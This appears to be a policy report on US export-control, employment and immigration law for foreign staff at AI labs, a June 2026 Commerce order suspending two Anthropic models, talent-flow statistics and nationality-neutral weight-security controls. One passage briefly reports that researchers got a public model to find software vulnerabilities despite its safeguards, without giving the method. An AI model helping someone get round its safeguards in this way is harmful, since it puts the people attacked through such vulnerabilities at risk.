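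When a company sponsors a foreign worker for certain visas, including the H-1B that many engineers hold, it must tell the immigration authorities whether the job will require an export licence, according to Mondaq's *New Guidance for Foreign Employee Export License Applications*.

A British colleague might not need a licence application, because some licence exceptions let companies release certain controlled technology to nationals of partner countries. Khawam and Schnabel found no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. This is because the law treats a disclosure to Chen as a shipment to China, which is under a US arms embargo. The restrictions on China therefore apply to him however trustworthy he is, and he is assessed individually only as part of a licence application.

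### Stricter rules for weapons, and how a control plan works

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on weapons-related technical data, take more of a person's past into account than the Commerce rules do. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that under ITAR, releasing technical data to a foreign person counts as exporting it to every country where that person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residence. The engineer from Nanjing who became a Canadian would therefore still count as Chinese. Because the government's policy is to refuse ITAR licences for Chinese nationals, a lab is unlikely to get approval to show her such data until she has a green card or American citizenship.

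ITAR's "substantive contacts" test looks at travel, business and personal ties instead of nationality alone. It offers her limited help, because the State Department wrote it for foreign companies that employ people from third countries and already have permission to hold American technical data. A lab in San Francisco can use the same questions in its own vetting, but good answers do not exempt it from any licence requirement.

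BIS looks for six parts in a company's technology control plan:

| Part of the plan | What it might mean at an AI lab |
|---|---|
| Management commitment | A named executive can stop a project that breaks the rules |
| Physical security | Only approved staff can enter the room where weapons-related tests take place |
| Information security | Separate accounts and folders for controlled files, with logs of who opens them |
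| Personnel screening | Checks of legal status, and closer vetting for the most sensitive access |
| Training | Engineers learn that an explanation in a meeting can be an export |
| Self-evaluation | Regular audits of whether people still have access they no longer need |

Defence contractors, chip companies and universities have used such plans for decades. At an AI lab the hardest part is information security, because controlled material can come from a model's answers as well as from stored files.

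### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

All these rules work only if a company can identify a controlled item and keep it from particular people. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the same controls to two entire models that Anthropic had just released.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

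On 12 June, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model anywhere or releasing it to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

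Lutnick said he was worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He relied partly on a 2018 law that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, a power it had never used before.

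The order was legally novel in several ways. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely, without handing over the technology or source code, was not an export. Members of Congress had introduced a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests they thought it lacked that power. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, officials had regularly sent chip companies private letters of this kind about particular Chinese customers, but had never sent one covering all foreigners worldwide.

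These doubts are strongest about customers, who send questions to a model on Anthropic's servers and get answers back. An employee who can copy the weights or read the code receives something much closer to what export law has always covered. The department might therefore defend an order limited to staff more easily than the one it issued, though it would still have to show that the information was controlled technology.

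Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers under export law (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Three days later, a second letter from Lutnick let Anthropic release Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, the public version.

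On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

### What the order showed about rules set by nationality

Lutnick was worried about Chinese and Russian military intelligence, but the order was much broader and required a licence even for a Canadian on a work visa at Anthropic. Yet it did not require one for a Chinese citizen with a green card, if the letter used "foreign person" in its usual legal sense. A Chinese intelligence officer can pose as a customer in Toronto, which is a reason for a broad rule on anonymous customers. That reason has little force for employees, whose identity and immigration papers Anthropic could check.

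The remedy had nothing to do with nationality either. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new safety filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. An American criminal could have used the same technique, and the filter applies to Americans too. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models, faster reports about misuse and joint research. None of the commitments it lists concerns who works at the company.

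The two sides still disagree about whether the danger justified any order. Anthropic, which has a great deal of money at stake, says that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Axios reported that the administration thought Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised its concerns. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own assessment of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026).

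Supporters of the order can point out that within 18 days it got the government a better filter and a set of promises from Anthropic. Kessler told the committee that other labs now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate with voluntary testing before release. He also said that such letters don't need the review by other departments that a licence application normally gets. That speed is useful in an emergency, but it also lets one department put a lab's foreign researchers out of work overnight without consulting others that might know whether the researchers pose a risk.

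No general rule on foreign employees' access to frontier models has followed. The withdrawal applied only to the two Anthropic models, and Khawam and Schnabel warn that any lab could receive a similar letter about a future one. They want BIS to publish a framework in advance so that labs know what to expect. The November rule that removed the entry for model weights also tightened remote access to chips, by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Because the test is where a company is headquartered, a Chinese engineer working for an American lab doesn't trigger it.

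### Why employment law separates national origin from citizenship

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers hiring, duties, promotion and dismissal, and it protects non-citizens who work in the United States.

The Supreme Court decided what "national origin" means in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Company* (1973). The company had refused to hire Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen living lawfully in Texas, as a seamstress because it hired only American citizens. The Court ruled for the company by eight votes to one. It held that national origin means the country where a person was born or from which their ancestors came, and that Title VII does not forbid discrimination by citizenship as such. People of Mexican ancestry made up more than 96 per cent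 of the company's San Antonio workforce, so it was hard to argue that the company was hostile to Mexicans.

The justices added that an employer still breaks the law if its citizenship rule has the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin. Farah's rule excluded all foreigners, whereas a lab that turned away Chinese citizens but hired Canadians and Germans would be singling out one country. The lab could argue that it objects to the Chinese government's power over its citizens, not to Chinese origin. A rejected applicant could reply that almost everyone the rule excludes is of Chinese origin. *Espinoza* does not settle which argument would win.

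Under Title VII's national security exception, an employer may reject or dismiss someone who cannot meet a security requirement that the government imposes under a statute or executive order. If a job involves classified information, for example, a lab can reject an applicant who cannot get a clearance. The exception does not cover an employer's own requirements, so a lab could not rely on it to restrict ordinary commercial work to citizens just because the work seemed sensitive.

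A lab that hires someone but keeps them off important projects may also face a claim. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court heard the case of a police sergeant who said her department had transferred her out of its intelligence division because she was a woman. It ruled that she had to show some harm to the terms of her job, but that the harm did not have to be significant. An engineer who lost access to a lab's best models because of his national origin could probably meet that test even if his pay stayed the same.

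### Whom the immigration statute protects

Section 1324b of the immigration laws, which Congress added in 1986, forbids employers with four or more staff to discriminate by citizenship status in hiring, firing or recruitment for a fee. It doesn't cover duties, promotions or access to files. It protects only American citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. Permanent residents lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, which usually happens after five years of permanent residence.

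The section allows an employer to discriminate by citizenship when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. An employer may also choose an American over an equally qualified non-citizen, but it must still consider the non-citizen.

Export law borrows this definition of a protected person but also exempts every permanent resident. The two laws therefore give different results for people whom a manager might think of simply as Chinese:

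| Employee | Needs a Commerce licence for technology controlled to China | Protected by section 1324b against citizenship discrimination in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Yes | No |
| Chinese citizen with asylum | No | Yes |
| Chinese citizen with a new green card | No | Yes |
| Chinese citizen who has held a green card for ten years and never applied for citizenship | No | No |
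| Canadian citizen born in China, on a work visa | Only if Canada needs one | No |
| American citizen born in China | No | Yes |

All six can still bring a claim under Title VII if an employer treats them worse because they were born in China.

An older civil-rights statute, section 1981, may fill some of the gap for people on visas. It guarantees everyone in the country the same right to make contracts, including employment contracts, "as is enjoyed by white citizens". The federal appeals court that covers California has read it to forbid discrimination by citizenship as well as race, and in *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms* (2024) applied it to an American who said that Meta preferred to hire visa holders. The appeals court that covers Texas held in 1987 that the statute did not stop a private company from discriminating against non-citizens, so a lab could defend a rule in Texas that might be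 unlawful in California.

### General Motors, SpaceX and the cost of too much caution

Employers have been penalized for excluding more people than export law requires. In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance agreed to pay the government $132,000 after the Justice Department found that it had limited a project involving ITAR data to people who held only American citizenship. ITAR would also have allowed permanent residents, refugees, people with asylum and Americans with a second citizenship to do the work.

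In April 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department discrimination case. The company had combined its export checks with the process every US employer uses to confirm that new staff may work, and it required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport. Neither check justified this requirement, because a green card is enough to prove the right to work and its holder is not a foreign person under export law. The settlement required General Motors to separate the two processes. At the same time, the department advised other employers that export law doesn't require them to limit jobs to citizens.

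The Justice Department's case against SpaceX was larger but ended without a ruling on whether the company had discriminated. In August 2023 the department accused SpaceX of discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying, and of refusing to hire them, between 2018 and 2022. SpaceX had said publicly that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents, but the law treats refugees and people with asylum the same way as those groups. According to the complaint, SpaceX hired more than 10,000 people in that period, only one of whom had asylum.

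SpaceX argued in a federal court in Texas that the Justice Department's in-house judges were unconstitutional. The court halted the department's case in November 2023, and in February 2025, under the Trump administration, the department moved to drop it for good. The outcome shows that enforcement depends on who runs the department, although individual workers can still bring their own claims. It does not establish that SpaceX's reading of export law was right.

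An AI lab could easily repeat these mistakes. If it worried about another order like the one in June and told recruiters to consider only citizens for work on new models, it would exclude permanent residents and refugees whom export law does not restrict. Section 1324b would protect most of them.

### California's law on background investigations

A lab that vets individuals instead of excluding a nationality may fall under California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) if it uses outside investigators. The act covers inquiries into someone's character, reputation or way of life, and requires notice, written permission and a copy of the report on request. An employer or firm that breaks these rules can owe the person at least $10,000.

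In *Stealth Stealing*, Tom Lyons (2026) argued that state laws giving applicants the right to a copy of their background report block counterintelligence checks, and he asked Congress to override those laws. If a report explains that investigators linked an applicant to a Chinese military institute through a payment to his wife, an applicant who really is an agent will learn which link to hide next time. The report could also expose a former colleague who spoke in confidence.

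But ICRAA blocks less than his testimony suggests. Most of its duties apply to reports from outside firms, so a lab whose own security staff interview an employee largely avoids them, though it may still have to hand over copies of any public records it collects. Its notice and permission requirements do not apply when an employer is investigating suspected misconduct, such as a bulk download. ICRAA mainly hinders routine screening of people nobody yet suspects, who have the strongest claim to know what an outside firm has written about them.

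Even if California's law were overridden, Congress would have to change the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act to keep the reports secret. The Act generally requires an employer that plans to reject someone because of a screening firm's report to give them a copy first. It lets federal agencies, but not private companies, withhold reports in some national-security investigations. Changing it would weaken a protection that covers job applicants nationwide.

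Secrecy would also make mistaken identity harder to correct. Chinese applicants are particularly at risk because Chinese names lose their tones and characters when written in English, and thousands of people can share a name like Wei Zhang. Lyons himself told senators to target the party-state and not the Chinese people, and he wants researchers under pressure from Beijing to be able to report it and get protection. They would be less likely to report it if the information could go into a file they were not allowed to see.

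Khawam and Schnabel suggest a narrower override that would apply only to defined sensitive jobs. It could protect sources while still telling applicants what they are accused of. For example, a lab might have to tell an applicant that it believes he holds a paid post at a particular institute, and let him respond, without having to reveal how it found out.

### Three decisions about Chinese staff

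To see how these laws would apply, suppose Chen, the Chinese citizen on a work visa, and Lin, the American citizen born in Shanghai, work at a lab in California on commercial projects that require no security clearance.

**May the lab refuse Chen access to model weights?** It must refuse if the weights or related files need a licence for China and it has not obtained one. Since November 2026 weights have not usually needed one, though another letter from Commerce could change that within hours. Without a licence requirement, the lab would be restricting him by choice. Section 1324b would not help Chen, because it doesn't cover access or protect people on work visas. A rule that kept weights from all non-citizens would have some support from *Espinoza* but might violate section 1981 in California. A rule for Chinese citizens alone would be riskier under Title VII. It is unsettled whether a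 court would see that rule as discrimination by citizenship or by national origin. The lab would be much safer restricting him because his job does not require the weights, or because he hid a payment from a Chinese company, as long as it treated others the same way.

**May it refuse to hire him?** A lab can generally decline to sponsor work visas for anyone, which would leave Chen little basis for a complaint. If it sponsors Canadians and Germans but rejects every Chinese citizen, he has a plausible claim under Title VII, with the same uncertainty about national origin. The lab might argue that nearly everything in the job requires an export licence he is unlikely to get. That defence would be stronger if he designed chips than if he worked on a chatbot, but a court could still ask why the lab did not apply for a licence. If Chen had recently received a green card, export law would no longer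 restrict him, and refusing to hire him because he is not American would violate section 1324b unless another law or a government contract required a citizen. The lab cannot refuse to hire Lin because of her birthplace, even if it calls her a security risk.

**May it question only its Chinese-born staff about their relatives?** This measure has the weakest legal footing of the three, although it sounds the mildest. The Supreme Court has said that national origin means birthplace, so the lab would be selecting people by a characteristic that Title VII protects. Lin would have to answer, but a colleague born in Ohio whose wife's parents live in Beijing would not. Courts have not settled whether the questions alone would harm Lin enough to support a claim under *Muldrow*. She would have a strong case if the lab moved her to another project because of her answers or her refusal to answer.

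The lab could lawfully ask everyone with access to the weights about close relatives and financial ties abroad. Immigrants would have more to report. If the lab restricted many of them as a result, they could argue that a neutral policy had an unjustified effect on people of one national origin. The lab would then have to show that the questions were necessary for the job. President Trump told federal agencies in 2025 to give such claims low priority, but employees can bring them without the government's help. No court has yet decided how much family information an AI lab needs to protect its weights.

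## How much American AI labs depend on foreign-born researchers

A rule against Chinese staff harms a lab more if it employs many of them, but no frontier lab publishes how many it has. Both sides of the dispute therefore rely on counts of people who write AI research papers, many of whom have never worked at a frontier lab. People use one of the most quoted figures, 38 per cent, to mean two different things.

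### Where the figures come from

The usual source is the Global AI Talent Tracker, by the Chicago think tank MacroPolo. It covers people who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. NeurIPS accepts between a fifth and a quarter of submissions, so MacroPolo treated them as roughly the top 20 per cent of AI researchers. It sorted them by the country where they took their first degree.

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports that 47 per cent of these researchers worldwide had a first degree from China in 2022, up from 29 per cent in 2019. Among those working at American institutions, 75 per cent had a first degree from China or the United States. The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* gives the split as 38 per cent Chinese and 37 per cent American. Yusuf Mahmood used the figure in this sense in his testimony to Congress.

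Khawam and Schnabel instead write in Just Security that 38 per cent of all researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had studied in China as undergraduates. That claim matches a web page labelled "Version 3.0" and also titled *The Global AI Talent Tracker*. There are good reasons to distrust that page. MacroPolo has closed, and a notice on its *Regional Dives* page said that its archived site would carry no new work. The newer page also puts the share of China-educated researchers who were working in China in 2019 at 16 per cent, compared with 37 per cent in the original data. And it supposedly covers every author of about 9,100 papers but counts only 4,622 people, which is hard to believe when most AI papers have several authors.

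The 38 per cent figure therefore applies to top researchers at American institutions in 2022, not to conference authors worldwide. The worldwide share has since risen to about half, according to The Economist's count of the 2025 conference, reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

Another common claim, that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign, comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *Voices of Innovation* examined 217 people who had published the most AI papers, or the most influential ones, at American institutions between 2010 and 2021. Its "foreign-born or foreign-educated" category included anyone who was born abroad, went to high school abroad or took any degree abroad, so an American with a master's degree from London would count. About 74 per cent of the 217 worked mainly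 at universities when they published, and most were late in their careers or retired, so the group is very different from the staff of a young AI company.

| Group | Share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| Top-tier conference authors worldwide, 2022 | 47% | First degree from China |
| Conference presenters worldwide, 2025 | About 50% | First degree from China |
| Top-tier conference authors at US institutions, 2022 | 38% | First degree from China |
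| 217 leading US-based researchers, 2022 | 70% | Born or educated in any foreign country |
| The same 217 researchers | 23% | Origin in China |

The gap between 23 and 38 per cent probably reflects differences in the researchers' ages. CSET's method favours people with long careers, while a conference paper may be a doctoral student's first publication. Chinese graduates are more common among younger researchers.

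### Why a Chinese degree does not make someone a Chinese national

Almost no one who counts researchers has data on their citizenship. Matt Sheehan, who worked on the original tracker, and Sophie Zhuang call an undergraduate degree "a rough proxy for country of origin". It can undercount or overcount Chinese researchers. Fei-Fei Li, who was born in Beijing, counts as American because she took her first degree at Princeton, while a South Korean who took one at Tsinghua University in Beijing counts as Chinese.

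The larger error comes from people who change their citizenship or immigration status after graduating. CSET cites a finding that about 74 per cent of foreign-born graduates from top American AI doctoral programmes planned to apply for permanent residence or citizenship once they could. Suppose 38 of 100 researchers have first degrees from China, and all 38 were originally Chinese citizens. If a third of them have since become American citizens and another third hold green cards, a ban on Chinese nationals would cover about 25 people, and a rule for foreign persons under export law would cover about 13. The degree count therefore cannot confirm Mahmood's inference that the vast majority of the 38 per cent are Chinese nationals, though the inference may be correct.

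### What is known about particular companies

The best evidence on a single lab concerns Meta. When Mark Zuckerberg announced the company's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named 11 researchers who would join it. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) describes a memo according to which all 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China. It also reports a joke told to new recruits in Meta's AI division, that the two languages they should know are Hack, Meta's programming language, and Mandarin.

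Eleven star recruits can't show the makeup of the lab's whole staff. Visa records cover more people but give less detail. Meta received approval for about 6,300 H-1B visas in 2025, second only to Amazon, but these visas cover every kind of skilled job and every nationality.

OpenAI has said more about immigration policy than about how many of its researchers are foreign-born. In April 2026 Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of its national security team, called foreign AI workers a "national strategic asset" and urged an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for them (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*, 2026).

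If Chen, the imaginary Chinese engineer on a work visa, became a US citizen, he would no longer face most of the legal obstacles to sensitive work. But citizenship takes many years. He must first get a green card, which Chinese-born applicants often have to queue for, and then usually wait another five years.

Hawks can object that his parents would still live in Hangzhou, within reach of the Chinese police. A faster process would also give officials less time to learn about him. But citizenship would make him eligible for a security clearance, so the government could investigate him itself. The proposal would work best if the government combined the faster path to citizenship with this investigation, instead of treating citizenship as proof of loyalty. The arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan six months later made it harder to win support for the idea. Alfozan had a green card and had lived in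 the United States for more than a decade.

The clearest case of a researcher leaving an American lab over its attitude to China is Yao Shunyu, who moved from Anthropic to Google. He explained in an October 2025 blog post that he left partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat. "I strongly disagree with the anti-China statements", he wrote, adding that he thought most of his colleagues would also disagree with them. But he gave other reasons too, and he did not complain of any restriction on his work. Because he moved to another American company, the United States did not lose a researcher.

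### Most who came have stayed

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up on the 100 researchers in the 2019 tracker who had earned their first degrees in China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research.

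These researchers had built careers in America before the worst of the tensions, so they may be more settled than someone who arrived in 2023. The sample is also small. Still, the result is evidence that Chinese researchers were not fleeing American AI, even though departures of Chinese scientists in other fields rose during the China Initiative.

The few who left were unusually important. Of the ten, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large Chinese technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities. Yang Zhilin, for example, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in China in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download, and many American start-ups build on them.

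A study of the Chinese company DeepSeek seems at first to contradict these findings. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the careers of 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's main papers for the Hoover Institution (2026). Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145, or 53.5 per cent, had worked and studied only at Chinese institutions. Eighty had spent time at an American institution, and most of them were now in China. Most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States had also returned to China.

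Sheehan and Zhuang began with people in America and tracked where they went, which gives a rate of departure. Johnston and Zegart began with people who had written papers for a Chinese company, so they were bound to find many who had returned and few who had stayed abroad. Johnston and Zegart's figures therefore cannot be used to estimate how likely a Chinese researcher in California is to leave. They show that China can build a leading AI company mainly with people who never trained abroad, though the 80 people with American experience were the most cited group in the study.

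### Fewer may be choosing to come

The United States seems to be doing less well at attracting new researchers than at keeping those already settled there. Nearly 70 per cent of researchers at the 2025 conference who had first degrees from China were working in China, around double the share in 2019, according to City AM. The Economist reports that 28 per cent of Chinese researchers with foreign graduate degrees had returned to China by 2025, compared with 12 per cent in 2019. Those it interviewed mentioned a strong job market, interesting work and being near their families.

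The number of Chinese-educated researchers working outside China has probably risen, even though their share of the conference's top-tier authors has fallen. They made up about 18 per cent of those authors in 2019 (63 per cent of 29 per cent) and about 15 per cent in 2025 (30 per cent of half). Over the same period, the number of accepted papers rose from 1,428 to 5,290, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. If the number of authors grew in line with the number of papers, about three times as many Chinese-educated authors were working abroad in 2025 as in 2019, and their share fell because the pool within China grew faster.

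China AI Atlas, a website that maps Chinese AI researchers, also cautions that a current snapshot may mislead in either direction, because recent student cohorts are very large and many of these students have not yet had to decide whether to go home.

American policy has given foreign researchers reasons to hesitate. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively" revoke the visas of some Chinese students, and by August President Trump was talking of admitting 600,000 Chinese students. In September he imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country, initially for one year. Immigration officials then said it did not apply to people who changed status from inside the United States. A lab could therefore usually avoid the fee when hiring a Chinese student finishing a doctorate at Stanford, but had to pay it to bring someone from Beijing or London.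 The fee may be too much for a small start-up, though a frontier lab can afford it for a researcher it badly wants.

Uncertainty may matter more than the fee. Metz and Tan report that many Chinese researchers have trouble getting visas and fear that officials will not let them back in if they travel abroad. The June 2026 export order, which briefly cut foreign staff off from Anthropic's newest models, gave them another reason to worry.

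### China recruits abroad and keeps its own people close

The Chinese government wants these researchers to return. Khawam and Schnabel describe a state recruitment programme called Qiming, and say that China has also pursued leading foreign researchers with no ties to the country. President Xi Jinping has set a goal of gaining "competitive advantages in talent competition" by 2035.

Recruitment can be a way to steal secrets as well as to compete for staff. In a report on Chinese economic espionage, Tromblay (2025) argues that talent programmes have led engineers inside American firms to pass on trade secrets, and ranks insiders as the most damaging channel. Labs can find it hard to tell an honest job offer from an attempt to buy secrets, because both can begin with the same email. An employee who leaves for a better post in Shanghai has done nothing illegal unless he takes protected information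 with him.

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told the country's leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. That spring, other outlets reported that some DeepSeek staff had handed in their passports. If such limits last, a researcher who returns to China may find it hard to leave again. The United States would then lose more by driving researchers away, because it might not get a second chance to hire them. The risk of being unable to leave China again may also keep some researchers in California.

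### Does exclusion hand talent to China?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025) that for every Chinese-born AI researcher the United States attracts, China has one fewer. If that is right, excluding a researcher deprives an American lab of the person's work and gives it to a Chinese rival. ITIF also published Tromblay's warning about insiders, and the two points are compatible.

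The one-for-one claim is too simple, because a researcher turned away from a frontier lab might join an American university, a chip company or a lab in London. But China is the obvious alternative for someone with family there and offers from its best companies. A ban across all the leading American labs would leave such a person with few equally good jobs outside China. Sheehan argued to Metz and Tan that the benefits of Chinese talent far outweigh the risk of espionage. Helen Toner told them that people see a wider crackdown as "a real threat to US companies' edge in AI".

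Supporters of exclusion say that labs rely on foreigners by choice and that Americans could do the work. A settlement in August 2026 gives them some support. OpenAI agreed to pay $3.2 million to resolve a Justice Department claim that it and its subsidiary Statsig had favoured visa workers over Americans (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI settles US claim it favoured visa workers*). The jobs were part of the process by which employers sponsor staff for green cards. OpenAI allegedly kept them off its careers website and required applications on paper (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI to pay $3.2 million to settle DOJ allegations it favored foreign workers*).

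The case is a reason to doubt a company's claim that it could find no suitable American. But an employer usually goes through this process for someone it already employs and wants to keep, and nothing in the allegations suggests that equally strong Americans were available for frontier research. The American share of top-tier researchers at US institutions rose from 31 per cent in 2019 to 37 per cent in 2022. The Chinese share also rose, while the share from all other countries fell from 42 to 25 per cent.

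Training more Americans is sensible but slow. A student who starts university now may need about ten years to finish a doctorate, while the American lead over China is measured in months. The government has not made this training a priority either. Lawfare reports that when asked about foreign-born scientists, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, stressed the electricians and technicians who build data centres, and proposed no visa reform.

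**Researchers who return to China take knowledge with them.** Hawks can point out that the gain from hiring a Chinese researcher may not last. If she spends five years at OpenAI and then joins DeepSeek, China gets her talent and much of what she learned. This is a strong objection to the one-for-one claim, and Yang's career shows how much one returning researcher can achieve.

The risk that a ban would send knowledge to China depends on whether it covers new applicants or existing staff. Of the 100 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's group, ten went to China over six years. If a ban forced labs to dismiss all 100 and only a third went to China, about 33 would take their knowledge there. A ban on new hires avoids that problem because people who never joined a lab don't know its secrets, but labs would still lose the work of the 90 who did not go to China.

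A country that relies on a rival's graduates gives the rival some power over it. In a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing could press researchers to come home or threaten their families, and American labs might lose many people when they were most needed. An abrupt ban on employing these researchers would cause much the same loss in peacetime, so this argument supports reducing the dependence gradually.

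One way for American labs to rely less on Chinese researchers is to recruit more from other countries. CSET found that 66 per cent of the 50 American AI start-ups on a 2019 Forbes list had an immigrant founder, and the Institute for Progress notes that India and Israel were the leading countries of origin. A general bar on foreign staff, like the one Trump administration officials reportedly floated, would prevent labs from hiring from these countries too.

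### A break-even calculation

A simple sum shows what each side has to believe. Suppose that a theft would erase the whole American lead, that the lead is seven months, and that the chance of such a theft in any year is 0.3. Suppose also that excluding Chinese nationals would halve that chance. The expected saving is

7 months × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.05 months of lead a year.

Exclusion therefore fails if it slows American research by more than about one month a year, or 9 per cent. Mahmood cited the seven-month estimate of the lead, and the other two numbers are invented.

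Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Lead | Yearly chance of theft | Share of thefts prevented | Months saved a year | Slowdown that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.3 | 50% | 1.05 | 8.8% |
| 3 months | 0.3 | 50% | 0.45 | 3.8% |
| 12 months | 0.3 | 50% | 1.80 | 15% |
| 7 months | 0.03 | 50% | 0.11 | 0.9% |
| 7 months | 0.6 | 50% | 2.10 | 17.5% |
| 7 months | 0.3 | 10% | 0.21 | 1.8% |

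The chance of theft matters most because it is the least certain estimate. Nobody has published evidence that would let a lab choose between 0.3 and 0.03. At 0.03, the policy saves about three days a year.

Halving the chance is also optimistic, because a rule about staff does not stop hackers. If hacking made up nearly half of thefts from AI labs, as it did on the Center for Strategic and International Studies' list, exclusion would have to stop almost every insider theft to halve the total. If exclusion stopped 60 per cent of insider thefts, it would save about 0.6 months.

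How much exclusion would slow the labs depends on how many people the rule removes and how hard they are to replace. If the labs lost a fifth of their researchers and progress slowed by the same proportion, they would lose 2.4 months a year, more than twice the saving in the first row. But progress also depends on chips, and colleagues would take over the most urgent projects, so the slowdown could be smaller. A 10% slowdown would set the labs back 1.2 months, still slightly more than the saving, while a 5% slowdown would set them back 0.6 months, making exclusion worthwhile. AI systems that do more of the research would reduce the loss further, but they would also make the stolen secrets more valuable.

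### What the sum leaves out

The calculation treats Chinese progress as fixed. If the excluded researchers sped up Chinese labs by half a month a year, exclusion would be worthwhile only if it slowed American research by less than about half a month.

It also assumes that one theft gives the thief everything, but a thief still needs chips to make full use of stolen work. Sheehan and Zhuang describe access to advanced chips as a major American advantage. At the July 2026 hearing, former White House adviser Ben Buchanan urged tougher action against chip smuggling, according to Defense One. Better enforcement against smuggling would reduce what a thief gains without removing anyone from a lab.

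After a theft, an American lab keeps working and may rebuild part of its lead within a year, though the harm from a stolen training method can last for years. A slowdown caused by missing researchers lasts until the lab replaces them.

Measuring everything in months of lead over China suits people who worry mainly about that race. It leaves out the risk that a terrorist could use a stolen model to build a biological weapon, which could justify large sacrifices even if the lead stayed the same. It also leaves out the harm to innocent people who lose their jobs.

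The calculation favours narrow limits over general bans. Suppose a lab restricted only the 2 per cent of its researchers who could copy raw model weights. Even if they stopped work entirely and progress slowed by the same 2 per cent, the lab would lose about a quarter of a month a year. With a seven-month lead and a 0.3 chance of theft, the restriction would make up for that loss if it prevented about one theft in nine.

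## Security measures that do not depend on nationality

A lab can reduce the harm a spy could do, without knowing who the spy is, by limiting what any one employee can see, copy or change and applying the same limits to everyone in the same job. Similarly, a bank can require two people to open its vault so that a dishonest clerk can't open it alone. These controls protect model weights better than algorithmic secrets, which staff can remember.

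### How the controls work

A lab can keep the weights on a few guarded servers and, as *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) recommends, let staff work with them only through software that makes the file hard to copy. Most jobs do not require access to the whole file. A lab can also use hardware to limit how fast data leaves the storage system. Suppose the weights take up five terabytes and the only line out carries one megabyte a second. Copying the file would take about 58 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit would not protect training methods, because a one-page description of one could pass through the same line in a few thousandths of a second.

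Two-person approval means nobody can move the weights or change their protections alone. It stops both a lone thief and a hacker who has stolen one employee's password. The lab in the earlier example had four spies among the 600 people with the most sensitive access. If it picked each second approver at random, a spy's request would reach another spy only about once in 200 attempts. The rule fails if two people conspire, or if a busy colleague approves requests without reading them. It also doesn't stop employees from revealing secrets in conversation.

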